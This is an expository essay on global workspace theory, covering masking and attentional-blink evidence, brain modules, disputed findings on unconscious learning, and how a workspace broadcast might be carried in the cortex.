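# Global workspace theory: how modules reach consciousness, and whether they are agents

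## Conscious access and the idea of a shared workspace

Global workspace theory tries to explain what happens in a mind when a piece of information becomes conscious. The psychologist Bernard Baars published it in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues have since developed it into a theory of the brain. The theory has to explain results that are easy to produce in a laboratory. An experimenter flashes a word on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, with meaningless shapes just before and after it, and the viewer reports only the shapes. If the same word then appears in plain view, the viewer responds to it faster than to an unrelated word. Some part of the brain must have recognized the word the first time, although the viewer could not mention it, think about it or base a decision on it.

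According to Baars, many specialised processes, or modules, work unconsciously and in parallel, each on its own kind of problem. A module's result becomes conscious when it enters the global workspace, a shared medium of small capacity, and is sent from there to all the other modules at once, which he called broadcast. The flashed word reached the modules for reading but did not enter the workspace.

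### Which sense of "conscious"

The theory concerns conscious access: the event in which a piece of information becomes available for report, reasoning, memory and voluntary action. Dehaene (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, a lecture course at the Collège de France, illustrates it with a driver who suddenly realises that the fuel light is on. The car's electronics registered the low tank first, but the driver can talk about it, remember it and look for a petrol station. (Baars used the phrase more narrowly. He kept "conscious access" for abstract contents such as beliefs, which have no colour or taste, and spoke of "conscious experience" for perceptions and images.)

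Conscious access differs from wakefulness, which Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) call "vigilance" in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*. Vigilance ranges from coma and anaesthesia through sleep to full alertness, and access requires some minimum level of it. In their simulations, signals from the brain stem raise the background firing of a wide network, which makes it easier for a stimulus to reach consciousness. But a wide-awake person still misses much of what is in front of them.

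Access also differs from attention, which selects some of the available information over the rest. A patient known as GY, who was blind in part of his visual field, responded faster and more accurately to targets in the blind region when a visible arrow had pointed to the right spot, but he still denied seeing them. Attention improved his responses without making the targets conscious. Lack of attention can also prevent access, as when people busy with another task fail to see something that sits at the centre of their gaze for 700 milliseconds. Dehaene concludes that attention is necessary for access but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary comes from a 2012 review by Michael Cohen and colleagues, who found no laboratory stimulus whose conscious perception survives every demanding attentional task. The lack of a counterexample so far does not prove that attention is necessary.

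A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to have a toothache, whether or not the person can report it. The philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, and the definitions leave open whether one can occur without the other. Workspace theorists have mostly wanted to equate the two. In Dehaene's formulation, global availability is what we experience as a conscious state. This claim is contested, and it does not follow from the meaning of "access".

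### Comparing the seen with the unseen

To learn what consciousness does, researchers need to compare cases where it is present with cases where it is absent, but people cannot observe the absence of their own consciousness. In *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, Baars (1988) addressed this problem with a method he called contrastive analysis, which compares two mental events that are as alike as possible except that only one is conscious. An ordinary hearing experiment might compare a 20-decibel sound with a 30-decibel sound, both of which the listener hears. A contrastive experiment compares a 30-decibel hum when it has just begun with the same hum after the listener has stopped noticing it. The nervous system apparently continues to represent the hum, so the comparison isolates what noticing adds.

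The method needs a rule for sorting the events. Baars counted people as conscious of something if they said so immediately afterwards and someone else could check that the report was accurate. This strict rule leaves out dreams and faint feelings, because he preferred missing real conscious events to counting false ones. He also pointed out that a reader lost in a novel is conscious without reporting anything, so a report is evidence of consciousness, not consciousness itself. Dehaene's group later asked viewers to rate visibility on every trial. *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* acknowledges that relying on people's word goes against a long tradition in experimental psychology, which preferred objective criteria from signal-detection theory, a statistical way of measuring how well someone's responses track a stimulus. The two rules classify patients like GY differently, because these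 patients can respond correctly to things they sincerely deny seeing.

Masking is one of two procedures that supply most of the pairs. It makes a brief stimulus invisible by showing another image just before or after it. One version from Dehaene's laboratory presents a digit for 16 milliseconds and then, after a variable delay, a group of letters for 250 milliseconds. Viewers tend to see only the letters when the delay is short, and the digit as well when it is longer. At an intermediate delay, the same person sees the digit on some trials and misses it on others, so the experimenter can sort physically identical trials by what the person reports.

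The attentional blink works differently. Viewers watch a rapid stream of items for two targets, and after noticing the first, they often miss the second if it follows within a fraction of a second. They miss it because they are still occupied with the first, not because it is fainter. In one experiment that Dehaene and colleagues describe, the missed words evoked large electrical responses over the visual areas at the back and sides of the brain. For about the first 180 milliseconds, these responses were practically indistinguishable from those to words that viewers saw. Yet viewers gave the missed words the lowest visibility rating, the same one they used when there was no word, so weak early processing does not explain why they missed them.

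In 2005, Peter Tse and colleagues pressed an important weakness of contrasts of this kind. A person who sees a word can also dwell on it, repeat it silently and memorise it, so a difference in brain activity between seen and unseen words may reflect those further activities instead of access. To remove this confound, Tse's group drew attention away from the stimuli, and then found signs of visibility only in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. Dehaene and colleagues replied that people whose attention is elsewhere may not have seen even the unmasked stimuli, since Tse's group had checked visibility in separate blocks where people did attend. This reply is a stronger objection to Tse's experiment than to his concern about the contrasts. The blink study does not rule out silent repetition, even though viewers looked at the same display and made similar hand movements whether or not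 they saw the word.

### The theatre and the blackboard

Baars compared conscious processes with unconscious ones and found a pattern. Conscious processes are slow, prone to error and limited to one thing at a time, but they can relate any content to any other. Unconscious processes are fast and reliable within a narrow field, and many can run at once, each more or less alone. Baars wondered why a cortex with tens of billions of neurons can consciously manage only a handful of unrelated items.

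Baars answered with the image of a theatre, which he traced through the French historian Hippolyte Taine back to Plato. Taine imagined a deep stage with a narrow lit strip at the front that has room for one actor, and a crowd moving about in the dark behind. In Baars's version, the actor in the light is the content of consciousness, the people behind the scenes are the unconscious influences that shape it, and everyone else is the audience.

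Baars denied that the theatre in this metaphor has a conscious spectator, telling the psychologist Susan Blackmore in an interview that no little self sits in it. A spectator who had to be conscious to follow the play would need another theatre inside their own head, and so on without end. The audience consists of unconscious modules, each of which uses what it can from the stage without having to understand the play.

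Baars's second image is closer to the mechanism. An auditorium is full of experts who don't understand one another's jargon and can address the whole room only by getting a message onto one large blackboard. Some experts compete for the space, and others work together to fill it. Artificial intelligence researchers had built "blackboard systems" like this in the 1970s, in which independent programs worked on a common problem by reading from and writing to a shared store. (Simple detectors had already competed with one another in Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium of 1959.) Baars drew on Hearsay, a blackboard system for recognising speech. Speech is ambiguous when taken a piece at a time. "I scream" and "ice cream" sound nearly the same, and it takes some knowledge of grammar to tell whether a verb or a noun should come next. Hearsay's programs therefore posted guesses that other programs could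 support or undercut. It could recognise almost 1,000 words from any male speaker in an ordinarily noisy room, which was good for its time.

By Baars's account, the team then improved the program for analysing sound so much that they no longer needed the blackboard, and they built a simpler system called Harpy. He compared this to learning a skill. Riding a bicycle at first takes conscious effort and the cooperation of many modules. With practice, one specialised process takes over and the rider is no longer conscious of the details.

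The blackboard explains less than Baars's tally of successes suggests, because he put some of the facts in at the start. As he said himself, the model assumes that unconscious modules are efficient, varied and able to run in parallel. He did derive other facts from it, which is a real gain. If a message needs at least the tacit consent of the audience to stay on the board, then contradictory messages cannot share it, so conscious contents come one after another and few fit at a time. However, a working blackboard in a computer is no evidence that the brain contains one.

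### From a shared store to a network of neurons

Dehaene, Changeux and the neurologist Lionel Naccache set out to fill that last gap. In *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) identified the workspace with a population of neurons whose long fibres connect distant regions of the cortex. They expected these neurons, which have no single location, to be especially numerous in the prefrontal and parietal regions. They then simulated the Stroop task, in which a person must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Their network could name colours or read words through direct connections, without using its workspace units. When they began to reward it for naming the ink colour despite a conflicting word, it made a series of errors and its workspace units became active in one pattern after another. After about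 30 trials, it settled on a pattern that amplified the colour and suppressed the word. From this model, they predicted that brain scans would show the workspace to be active while a person learns a new task, during effort, and after mistakes.

In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) extended the hypothesis from mental effort to consciousness in general. They argued that some tasks require consciousness, including holding information for more than a brief time and combining mental operations in a new way. The neural version of the theory is called the global neuronal workspace (GNW), while GWT here means Baars's psychological theory.

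On the GNW account, a stimulus can stay unconscious for two different reasons, which Dehaene and colleagues used in 2006 to classify processing as subliminal, preconscious or conscious. Processing is subliminal when the stimulus is too weak to set off lasting, widespread activity, even if the person is attending to it, as with the masked word at the beginning of this section. Processing is preconscious (the term is Freud's) when the stimulus is strong enough but attention is engaged elsewhere, as with the second target in the attentional blink. A preconscious stimulus can still become conscious if the workspace becomes free before the stimulus's trace fades, which takes a few hundred milliseconds. Processing is conscious when the stimulus is strong and receives attention, as with the first target in the blink, which the viewer can keep in mind and report.

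They used the classification to reconcile brain-imaging studies that had tied conscious vision to early activity in visual areas with others that had tied it to later activity in parietal and frontal areas. On their reading, the studies had made different comparisons. Comparing masked with unmasked words, when people attend to both, contrasts subliminal with conscious processing, and the difference appears both early and late. When attention is elsewhere, the same comparison contrasts subliminal with preconscious processing, and only the early difference remains. Comparing seen with missed targets in the attentional blink contrasts conscious with preconscious processing, and the difference begins only 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus. The solution is neat, but they devised it with most of these results already in hand, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would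 be.

Dehaene still calls the classification controversial, and the dispute concerns the preconscious category. In an experiment by George Sperling, people glimpsed a grid of letters and insisted that they had seen them all, but could name only three or four. If a marker appeared just after the letters had gone, however, they could name whichever letter it indicated. The founders of the workspace theory disagree about what entered the workspace. Baars took the result as proof of brief conscious access to the whole grid. Dehaene and colleagues consider the grid preconscious, meaning available but not yet accessed, and think the viewers mistook being able to attend to any letter for having seen every one. Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme think the viewers may have experienced all the letters without being able to report them.

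The first thing to settle is whether entry to the workspace works by a threshold or by some other rule. The German philosopher Johann Herbart wrote in 1824 of a "threshold of consciousness" that an idea crosses when it is strong enough. The GNW has a similar threshold. Activity above a certain level grows until it takes over the network, while activity slightly below that level dies away. Baars thought strong activation was necessary but not sufficient, because a constant hum or a practised movement fades from consciousness without any obvious loss of strength.

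The other question is whether the modules competing for access to the workspace are agents. Baars describes them as experts that compete, form coalitions and vote, and he wrote that the processors in a system like Hearsay "decide what to take on and what to ignore." This may be only a convenient way to talk about circuits and programs. But if a module does pursue its own goal against rivals, it begins to resemble an agent, and a mind with a workspace would then contain a great many agents.

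## Modules and what they can do unconsciously

Whether a module could be an agent depends on what counts as a module, and writers use the word differently. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the strictest notion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). His modules are mainly systems for perception and for understanding language. Each handles one kind of input, works fast, and starts up whether or not the person wants it to. Most important to Fodor, a module cannot draw on information from the rest of the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Thinking and deciding, in Fodor's view, are not modular, because anything a person knows may bear on them.

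Baars cited Fodor when he defined a specialised processor as a fairly unified set of processes that together serve one function, but Baars's modules are much looser than Fodor's. Many are skills practised until they run automatically. They can contain other modules, and their boundaries shift with the task. A cyclist uses balance, vision and steering as one unit, then uses the same sense of balance to walk after getting off the bicycle. Baars's modules can also use information from one another. In "old men and women are delightful", grammar alone does not settle whether the women are old, so the grammar module needs information from the module for meaning.

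Baars reviewed a set of experiments on how closed a module is. People heard a fragment such as "They all rose", in which "rose" has to be a verb, and then decided as quickly as they could whether a string of letters was an English word. If the fragment had already settled the meaning of "rose", they should have been quicker with "stood" than with "flower", but this difference appeared only after the first few hundred milliseconds. The module that looks up words therefore seems to be closed, in Fodor's sense, only briefly.

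In the GNW, a module is a local circuit of the cortex distinguished by its wiring, so an anatomist could look for one. *Book Summary*, an online digest of Dehaene's 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*, gives the visual areas as an example. The first of them, V1, connects mostly to its neighbour V2, and V2 mostly to V1 and V3, whereas the workspace neurons have fibres that reach across the brain. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan doubted that modules have clear edges. In *Embodiment and the Inner Life* (2010), he compared the problem to counting the groups in a busy department store. A family is a group, and so is the crowd at a cash desk or everyone in the shoe department, and a child standing between two departments may belong to both or neither. Similarly, a brain process may involve a few hundred neurons that respond to motion or the hundreds of millions that support working memory,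 and processes can share neurons. If he is right, there is no single correct number of modules in a brain, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count them as agents.

Shanahan also rejected the idea of one module for each whole behaviour, such as foraging or grooming. When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, people see one picture for a few seconds and then the other. So perceptual processes must compete with each other, not only the behaviours that follow from them.

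Workspace theory does not need most of the properties on Fodor's list. It needs modules to be specialised, because otherwise one module would gain nothing from another's result. They must also run in parallel, since that is how the theory explains the large capacity of unconscious processing. Direct exchange between them must be limited, because a broadcast would be redundant if every module could already reach every other. Modules do not have to be innate or especially fast, or to have fixed boundaries. Complete closure would harm the theory, because a module that could take in nothing from outside its own domain could make little use of a broadcast.

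Some direct exchange must occur, though. In Shanahan's version, automatic behaviour runs on direct links between sensory and motor processes. Scott and colleagues (2018) reported that people can also form new associations between stimuli from two different senses when they are conscious of neither. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that modules for different senses can combine new information only through the workspace. A defender can answer that the theory has always allowed limited direct exchange, but each direct route that experimenters find reduces what the workspace is needed to explain.

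### Recognition without awareness

Some evidence for unconscious modules predates most masking research. An animal that hears a new noise turns towards it, and its heart rate and breathing change. If the noise repeats regularly, this reaction fades. The Russian physiologist Y. N. Sokolov found that the reaction returns when the noise becomes louder, softer or shorter, or doesn't occur when it is due. A detector that had merely become less sensitive might respond again to a louder noise, but hardly to a softer one or to silence. Sokolov inferred that the nervous system keeps an accurate model of the sound it has stopped reacting to. Baars added recordings by E. R. John, who found activity related to a repeated visual stimulus throughout the brain at first, but only in the visual system once the reaction had faded. One would expect this if a module continues to process the stimulus after the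 broadcast has stopped.

Baars also uses a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg to show how rigidly such a process can run. People held a few digits in memory, say 8, 5, 2, 9, 1 and 3, then saw one digit and decided whether it was in the set. Their response time grew with the size of the set but did not depend on where in the set the matching digit stood. The automatic search apparently continues to the end of the set even after finding a match, whereas someone searching consciously would stop there.

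Masking gives a tighter test, because the viewers report what they saw. According to *Book Summary*, nobody sees a masked word that lasts about 40 milliseconds, and at about 50 milliseconds people see it roughly half the time. In priming experiments, a hidden word (the prime) speeds up the response to the same word shown visibly less than a second later, even when the prime is "radio" and the visible word is "RADIO". A hidden "range" also speeds up the response to "RANGE", but a hidden "anger", which has the same letters, does not. These results show only that the brain has recognised the spelling regardless of upper or lower case, although *Book Summary* takes them as a sign that it has processed the meaning of the prime.

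The evidence that people process the meaning of hidden words is stronger when the hidden word (the prime) differs from the visible one (the target). People who have to say whether "piano" is an object or an animal do it more easily after a hidden "chair" than after a hidden "cat". Similarly, people asked whether a visible digit is larger or smaller than 5 answer faster when a hidden digit before it lies on the same side of 5. This still happens when the prime is the written word "four" and the target is a numeral, or when the target is spoken aloud. The effect also shrinks with numerical distance, so before a visible 4, a hidden 4 helps most, a hidden 3 helps less, and a hidden 2 helps least. Since 2 and 3 require the same answer, a learned link between digits and buttons would not produce that difference, so some module must be representing something like quantity.

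Hidden stimuli can have more complicated effects. Chess masters judge faster whether a visible position is a check if a masked position, shown for 20 milliseconds, was also a check. In epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, hidden words such as "danger" and "poison" raised activity near the amygdala, a region involved in fear, while "fridge" and "sonata" did not. When experimenters showed five hidden arrows one after another, people who felt they were guessing still did better than chance at naming the direction most of the arrows pointed. So an unconscious process can add up several pieces of evidence, at least when they are all of the same kind.

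### Two operations in a row

Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, asked whether one module can use another module's result without consciousness. Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill, in *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, give the example of adding 2 to a digit and then saying whether the result is larger or smaller than 5. When the digits were masked, people did better than chance at the arithmetic or the comparison alone, but not when they had to apply one to the result of the other.

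A fall in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, because errors in the first step carry over into the second. Stronger evidence is that the second operation at first takes the original digit as its input instead of the output of the first. If the digit is 4, the right answer is "larger", because 4 + 2 is larger than 5, but comparing 4 itself with 5 gives "smaller". Both modules seem to receive the digit and start work at the same time, although the comparison should wait for the sum. According to GNW, a module needs the workspace to pass its result to the next.

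In 2012, the psychologists François Ric and Dominique Muller reported an experiment in which participants apparently followed an instruction they could not see, which told them either to add digits they could not see or simply to represent them. This would mean that people can switch tasks, combine information over time and do arithmetic without awareness. Tal and Mudrik (2024) repeated the experiment in two large preregistered studies, with better checks on whether people had seen the instruction or the digits, and did not find the effect. The limit on unconscious chaining therefore still stands, though failing to find an effect cannot rule out that some other arrangement of stimuli would produce it.

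### Learning which choice pays

A module that could learn which actions bring rewards would look much more like an agent than one that only recognises digits. Psychologists call this instrumental conditioning. It differs from Pavlovian conditioning, in which a person learns to react to a signal without choosing anything, as when someone starts to sweat at the sight of a face that experimenters have paired with a burst of noise.

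Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, reported that people can learn by reward and punishment without seeing the signals. Twenty people lay in a scanner and watched a masking pattern that hid an unfamiliar symbol for 33 or 50 milliseconds. They then chose between a safe response, which paid nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won £1 with one symbol, lost £1 with another, and made no difference with a third. People could see the result, and the experimenters told them that it depended on the hidden symbol and encouraged them to follow their intuition. Each person did three sessions of 120 trials, with new symbols in each session. Someone who always made the same choice, or chose at random, would on average have won nothing.

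By the end, people were choosing correctly about 63 per cent of the time, and they won £7.50 on average. Most of the improvement came in the first half of a session. When the experimenters uncovered the symbols, people said they had never seen them, yet they preferred the ones that had paid.

A simple rule for learning from trial and error, Q-learning, fitted the choices. It keeps a running value Q for each symbol and corrects it after every risky response:

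Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (R − Q(old))

R is the payment, the difference in brackets is the prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2 and a symbol starts at zero, one win of £1 raises its value to 0.20 and a second win raises it to 0.36. A higher value makes the risky response more likely. The rule does not require any understanding of the task. Activity in the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to reward, tracked both the values and the prediction errors. The visual cortex gradually came to respond differently to winning and losing symbols, but showed no sign of prediction errors. Pessiglione and colleagues suggested that the visual areas distinguish the symbols and the striatum attaches values to them. They did not find the region that turns a value into a movement.

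All of this depends on people not having seen the symbols. To check, the experimenters showed two masked symbols three seconds apart, after the learning sessions, and asked whether they were the same or different. People were right 48 per cent of the time. Their average d′ was 0.08. This is a measure of how well someone tells two things apart, and it is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart at all. In this test,

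d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of different pairs that the person calls different, F is the share of identical pairs that the person calls different, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

An average near chance suggests that people couldn't tell the symbols apart, but the check could have missed some who could. Each person had 120 trials, and someone could get 70 of them right, or 58 per cent, without differing significantly from chance. Pessiglione and colleagues found no significant relation between how well people told the symbols apart and how much they won, but the correlation was 0.26, and with only 20 people the true figure could be above 0.6. They had also dropped two participants who could describe parts of the symbols. This was right, but both had won unusually large amounts, which shows how much seeing even part of a symbol helps.

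Other laboratories found similar effects at first. *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* reported that people accepted a gamble about 65 per cent of the time after a hidden winning cue and 40 per cent after a hidden losing one, provided they were attending to the spot where the cue appeared. Pine, Mendelsohn and Dudai (2014) reported that such early experiences can form lasting preferences without consciousness. *Book Summary* presents an experiment of Pessiglione's design as evidence of an unconscious value system.

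Later studies with stricter checks on awareness did not find unconscious instrumental conditioning. *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning* (Reber, Samimizad and Mormann, 2018) found that learning correlated with the ability to tell the cues apart, and that no learning remained after excluding conscious contributions. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. The first used a more sensitive version of the masked task. The second hid the cues with continuous flash suppression, in which a changing pattern shown to one eye keeps the other eye's picture out of awareness. The cue, action and reward could then overlap in time, so nobody had to remember a faded cue until the reward came. This experiment also used a reward that is appetising in itself instead of money. Both experiments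 gave evidence that no learning took place.

The most direct challenge was an attempt to replicate Pessiglione's original study. In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) registered a plan to repeat its design and to test an improved version only if the replication succeeded. In FORRT's atlas of replications, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* lists the replication as failed, with evidence that no unconscious learning occurred.

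In *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) then tested whether people can use hidden cues whose value they already know. In one condition, participants spent 70 trials learning about visible symbols and another 70 responding to the same symbols behind masks. In the other, the symbols were masked throughout. After each choice, participants judged whether the symbol was symmetrical and said whether they had any confidence in that judgement. The experimenters discarded every masked trial with a correct and confident answer, and excluded 12 of the 38 participants for giving too many such answers.

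d′ for winning against losing symbols was 2.90 when the symbols were in plain view and 0.03 when they were masked. Skora and colleagues used a Bayes factor to judge whether the masked result showed an absence of learning or only a weak experiment. This factor divides the probability of the data if there was learning by their probability if there was none. It was 0.06, so the data were about 17 times as probable without learning. After registering the study, they raised the effect they expected above the 0.7 they had first taken from Pessiglione's results. A larger expected effect makes it easier to find evidence of absence, but they showed that the conclusion holds for any expected effect of 0.32 or more.

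In the other condition, people learned about the symbols in plain view, but they also performed at chance once masks hid the symbols. This result might surprise a reader of the priming studies, and it is the stronger evidence against unconscious action.

Their d′ fell to −0.26, with a Bayes factor of 0.08. A value someone has already learned does not seem to guide their choice when they are unaware of the cue.

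This conclusion is open to doubt because the masks may have worked so well that the symbols hardly reached any module. The experimenters also discarded the correct and confident trials, on which a symbol had probably got furthest into the brain. Response times might have revealed unconscious processing, but they were inconclusive. Skora and colleagues replied that people in Scott's experiments had still associated unseen pictures with sounds despite similar masks. This is suggestive, but those experiments used different people and an easier task. Overlooked awareness cannot explain the result. Someone who recognised a symbol by a feature other than its symmetry might have been wrongly counted as unaware, but that would have produced apparent learning, and there was none.

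On balance, the failures are stronger evidence, mainly because one copied the original design and several checked awareness on every trial instead of once at the end. However, most come from one circle of researchers, and they used symbols that people learned about within an hour or so.

### What a module does alone

Hidden rewards can affect how hard people try. In *How the brain translates money into force* (2007), people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not report how much was at stake. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review of research on animal sentience, describes former opioid addicts who pressed a lever for doses of morphine too small to feel. It notes that in most such studies the experimenters had told people what to do and why, so the results do not show that people could learn the task from hidden rewards. Hidden signals can also hold back an action. Skora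 and colleagues cite experiments in which a masked stop signal slowed or cancelled a response, and suggest that stopping a prepared action may not require awareness of the signal, while choosing between two actions does.

Whether memory can work unconsciously is less settled. Dehaene and Naccache argued that holding information for more than a brief time requires consciousness. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (2026), a multi-site study whose plan reviewers approved in advance, concluded that working memory can operate on unconscious information. The effect was stronger in people who perceived the stimuli better, so a little awareness may have contributed, although the study also reported that its measures were reliable and valid.

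A module can therefore recognise a word, estimate a quantity, keep track of a repeated sound and change the speed or force of a response, all without the workspace. It can even trigger a whole action at the wrong moment. Baars describes someone who had heard knocks at the office door all morning and then answered the telephone by shouting "Come in". Nobody has reliably shown that a module can pass its result to a second arithmetic step, or learn from hidden cues which action brings a reward. Baars describes modules as serving goals, but in the experiments on effort the goal came from instructions that people had consciously understood. In his lectures of 2008–09, Dehaene said that some of Freud's ideas, including an unconscious with its own intentions and desires, have no counterpart in current research.

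## The workspace and its broadcast

In workspace theory, a module that has recognised a word needs a broadcast to make the word available to every other module that could use it. Baars's images of a stage and a blackboard suggest that the module copies its result into a separate container, where the others can find it. Several later writers reject this picture. Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, compared the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network and denied that it is a unit that stores or processes information. A commentary on Baars in The Integrity Papers concludes that the workspace contains nothing, because the modules act on one another directly and mutual inhibition determines which dominates. On this reading, a module's state enters the workspace when it gains enough influence over the brain's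 long-distance connections to affect most other modules. The state does not move, so if a visual area has recognised a face, the activity that represents the face stays in that area.

### One cycle

Suppose someone is reading a novel when a glass breaks in the kitchen. Until then, modules for vision and language have together kept the story in the workspace. The sound reaches the auditory modules, which work out its loudness, direction and type in parallel and unconsciously. Their activity then competes with the activity that supports the story, and each tends to suppress the other. The sound has an advantage if it is loud or sudden, or if it matters to the reader, who may have a small child in the kitchen.

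If the activity for the sound passes the threshold, it spreads over the long-range connections and replaces the story in the workspace. Most modules have nothing to contribute, but those for memory, emotion, speech and movement respond to the sound. The reader turns towards the kitchen, remembers the glass that someone left on the edge of the counter, and is ready to say "What was that?" These responses alter the next round of competition, so the remembered glass may replace the sound, and the story may return a few moments later.

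In *Global workspace dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) estimate that a broadcast lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, so several could follow one another within a second. They cite recordings by Walter Freeman's group from humans and rabbits, in which the electrical pattern over a whole hemisphere stayed stable for about that long and then collapsed within 5 to 10 milliseconds. A series of broadcasts might well look like this, but nobody has shown that each stable pattern is a broadcast.

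### What broadcasting adds

The brain could instead send each result only to the modules that need it. If every module had a private line to every other, *n* modules would need *n*(*n* − 1) one-way lines, or 9,900 for 100 modules. With a shared medium, each module needs only one line in and one line out, or 200 altogether. The main advantage of a broadcast, though, is that nothing has to determine beforehand which module needs which result, as it would for private messages. Before the glass broke, for example, the reader had probably never needed a line from that sound to the memory of that counter. Baars and colleagues compare a broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes to everyone because nobody can know in advance who will have to act, and which people interpret according to where they are.

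Broadcasting also differs from leaving a result in a shared store, such as a file that many programs can open. A stored result has no effect until a module retrieves it, whereas a broadcast affects the receiving modules whether or not they were searching for it. Workspace theorists disagree about whether the workspace is also a store. Baars and Franklin (2003) called it "a fleeting memory capacity" with widely distributed contents, while Shanahan denied that it involves storage. The disagreement may be mostly about wording. In a network of neurons, a pattern can affect other regions for as long as it stays active, so holding a content and sending it out can be the same activity. When the activity stops, nothing remains in the workspace, although the receiving modules may have formed a memory.

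### Coalitions and the limit on capacity

A conscious content usually needs more than one module. In an example from Baars and colleagues, seeing a coffee cup draws on separate maps in the cortex for the object's identity, colour and texture. These maps are connected in both directions, so those with compatible activity strengthen one another and suppress rival combinations. Seeing a single star on a dark night depends on a different coalition, in which the early visual areas, with their fine spatial detail, matter most. James Newman likewise described coalitions that compete and cooperate until one produces a single "global message".

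In his 2010 book, Shanahan illustrates a change of coalition with a dog on a country walk. The dog is sniffing at a dead rat, and processes for smell and movement are working closely together. Then he hears the bark of a spaniel he knows. The first coalition breaks up, another forms, and the dog goes to greet the spaniel. Shanahan describes each coalition as an attractor, a pattern of activity that the network tends to settle into, and the bark as an event that changes which patterns are stable.

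Shanahan acknowledges that a dog could do all this without a workspace, because evolution and learning have already built both combinations. He thinks the workspace is needed for new combinations, since it lets modules that have never worked together form a coalition. This gives the workspace a definite function, but Scott and colleagues found that people can associate two stimuli from different senses without being conscious of either, which counts against the strongest version of the claim.

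Baars and colleagues say that only one coalition wins at a time because all broadcasts go to much the same receivers and so interfere with each other. For example, people can see the Necker cube, a line drawing, as facing either of two ways, but never both at once. A conscious moment can still hold between one and four unrelated items, and Baars and colleagues suggest that this capacity is small because each broadcast reaches the whole brain. Interference explains well why incompatible contents exclude each other, but less well why a tune and an unrelated taste should compete, or why the limit is about four items and not ten. Baars and colleagues concede that the limit still lacks a satisfactory explanation.

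In the 2013 paper, Baars and his co-authors add that a content that wins the competition stays in the workspace only if the receiving modules send support back to its source. They imagine a lecture at which students have clickers and can keep the lecturer on a point until they have understood it. In the brain, the receiving modules prolong the broadcast through their feedback until they have adapted to what is new in it. Their support then weakens, and a competing content takes over. This would explain why a constant hum fades from consciousness without getting any quieter.

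The evidence for this condition is indirect. In brain scans of people learning to search for a sound, parietal and prefrontal regions are active at first, but after enough practice only the auditory region is. This fits the idea that receivers stop responding once they have adapted. However, the change happens over a period of practice, not within a fraction of a second, and the scans do not show that a loss of feedback removed anything from consciousness. A toothache is also hard to explain, because it can stay conscious for hours after the rest of the brain has had time to adapt. Baars could reply that pain keeps changing, or that modules for emotion keep supporting it, but testing the condition would then require an independent measure of support. The brain must also stop mutual support from growing without limit. Baars and colleagues note that runaway excitation resembles an epileptic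 seizure, and their account relies on inhibition to prevent it.

### The anatomy

The long-range neurons of the GNW are especially dense in prefrontal, parietal and temporal areas and in the cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner side of each hemisphere. Shanahan lists several large bundles of fibres that could carry a broadcast, including the superior longitudinal fasciculus, which runs between the back and the front of the brain, and the corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres. A fatty coating makes signals travel faster along these fibres than along the short ones within a region. Other long fibres run to and from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. In 2006 Shanahan left open whether the broadcast is carried by these fibres, by the bundles that link cortical areas, or by both.

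Shanahan also asked what pattern of connections would let a local event influence the whole brain quickly. His answer is a "small-world" network, which combines dense local connections with a few long ones. Two measures define it. The path length between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest route between them. The clustering coefficient of a node with *k* neighbours is

C = (number of pairs of neighbours that share a link) ÷ (*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

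A node's clustering coefficient, C, is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that share a link. Four neighbours make six pairs, so if three of those pairs are linked, C is 0.5. A small-world network has an average path length close to that of a random network of the same size, but a much higher average C. Local clusters can therefore process information separately, and signals can still travel from any cluster to any other in a few steps. In Shanahan's version of the theory, the best-connected nodes and the links between them form a "connective core", through which the broadcasts pass.

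The mammalian cortex has small-world connections, but Shanahan reports that the nervous system of the nematode worm *C. elegans* has them too. Short paths are therefore weak evidence of a workspace, though a brain without them would be poorly suited to one.

None of these proposals includes a central place where everything comes together. Baars and colleagues think a broadcast can start anywhere in the cortex and thalamus. It would start in visual areas when a person sees an object, and in the prefrontal cortex when a person feels that a word is on the tip of their tongue. They cite a 2012 experiment by Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, who showed monkeys a different image in each eye so that only one image reached awareness. Most of the neurons they recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex responded according to which image the monkey perceived. Yet perception still alternates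 between rival images after the prefrontal cortex is removed on both sides. Prefrontal activity apparently reflects the outcome of the competition, but the region isn't necessary for the competition to occur. This is a problem for any theory that places the workspace only in the prefrontal cortex, but less of a problem if the workspace is a distributed network that can keep working after losing a part.

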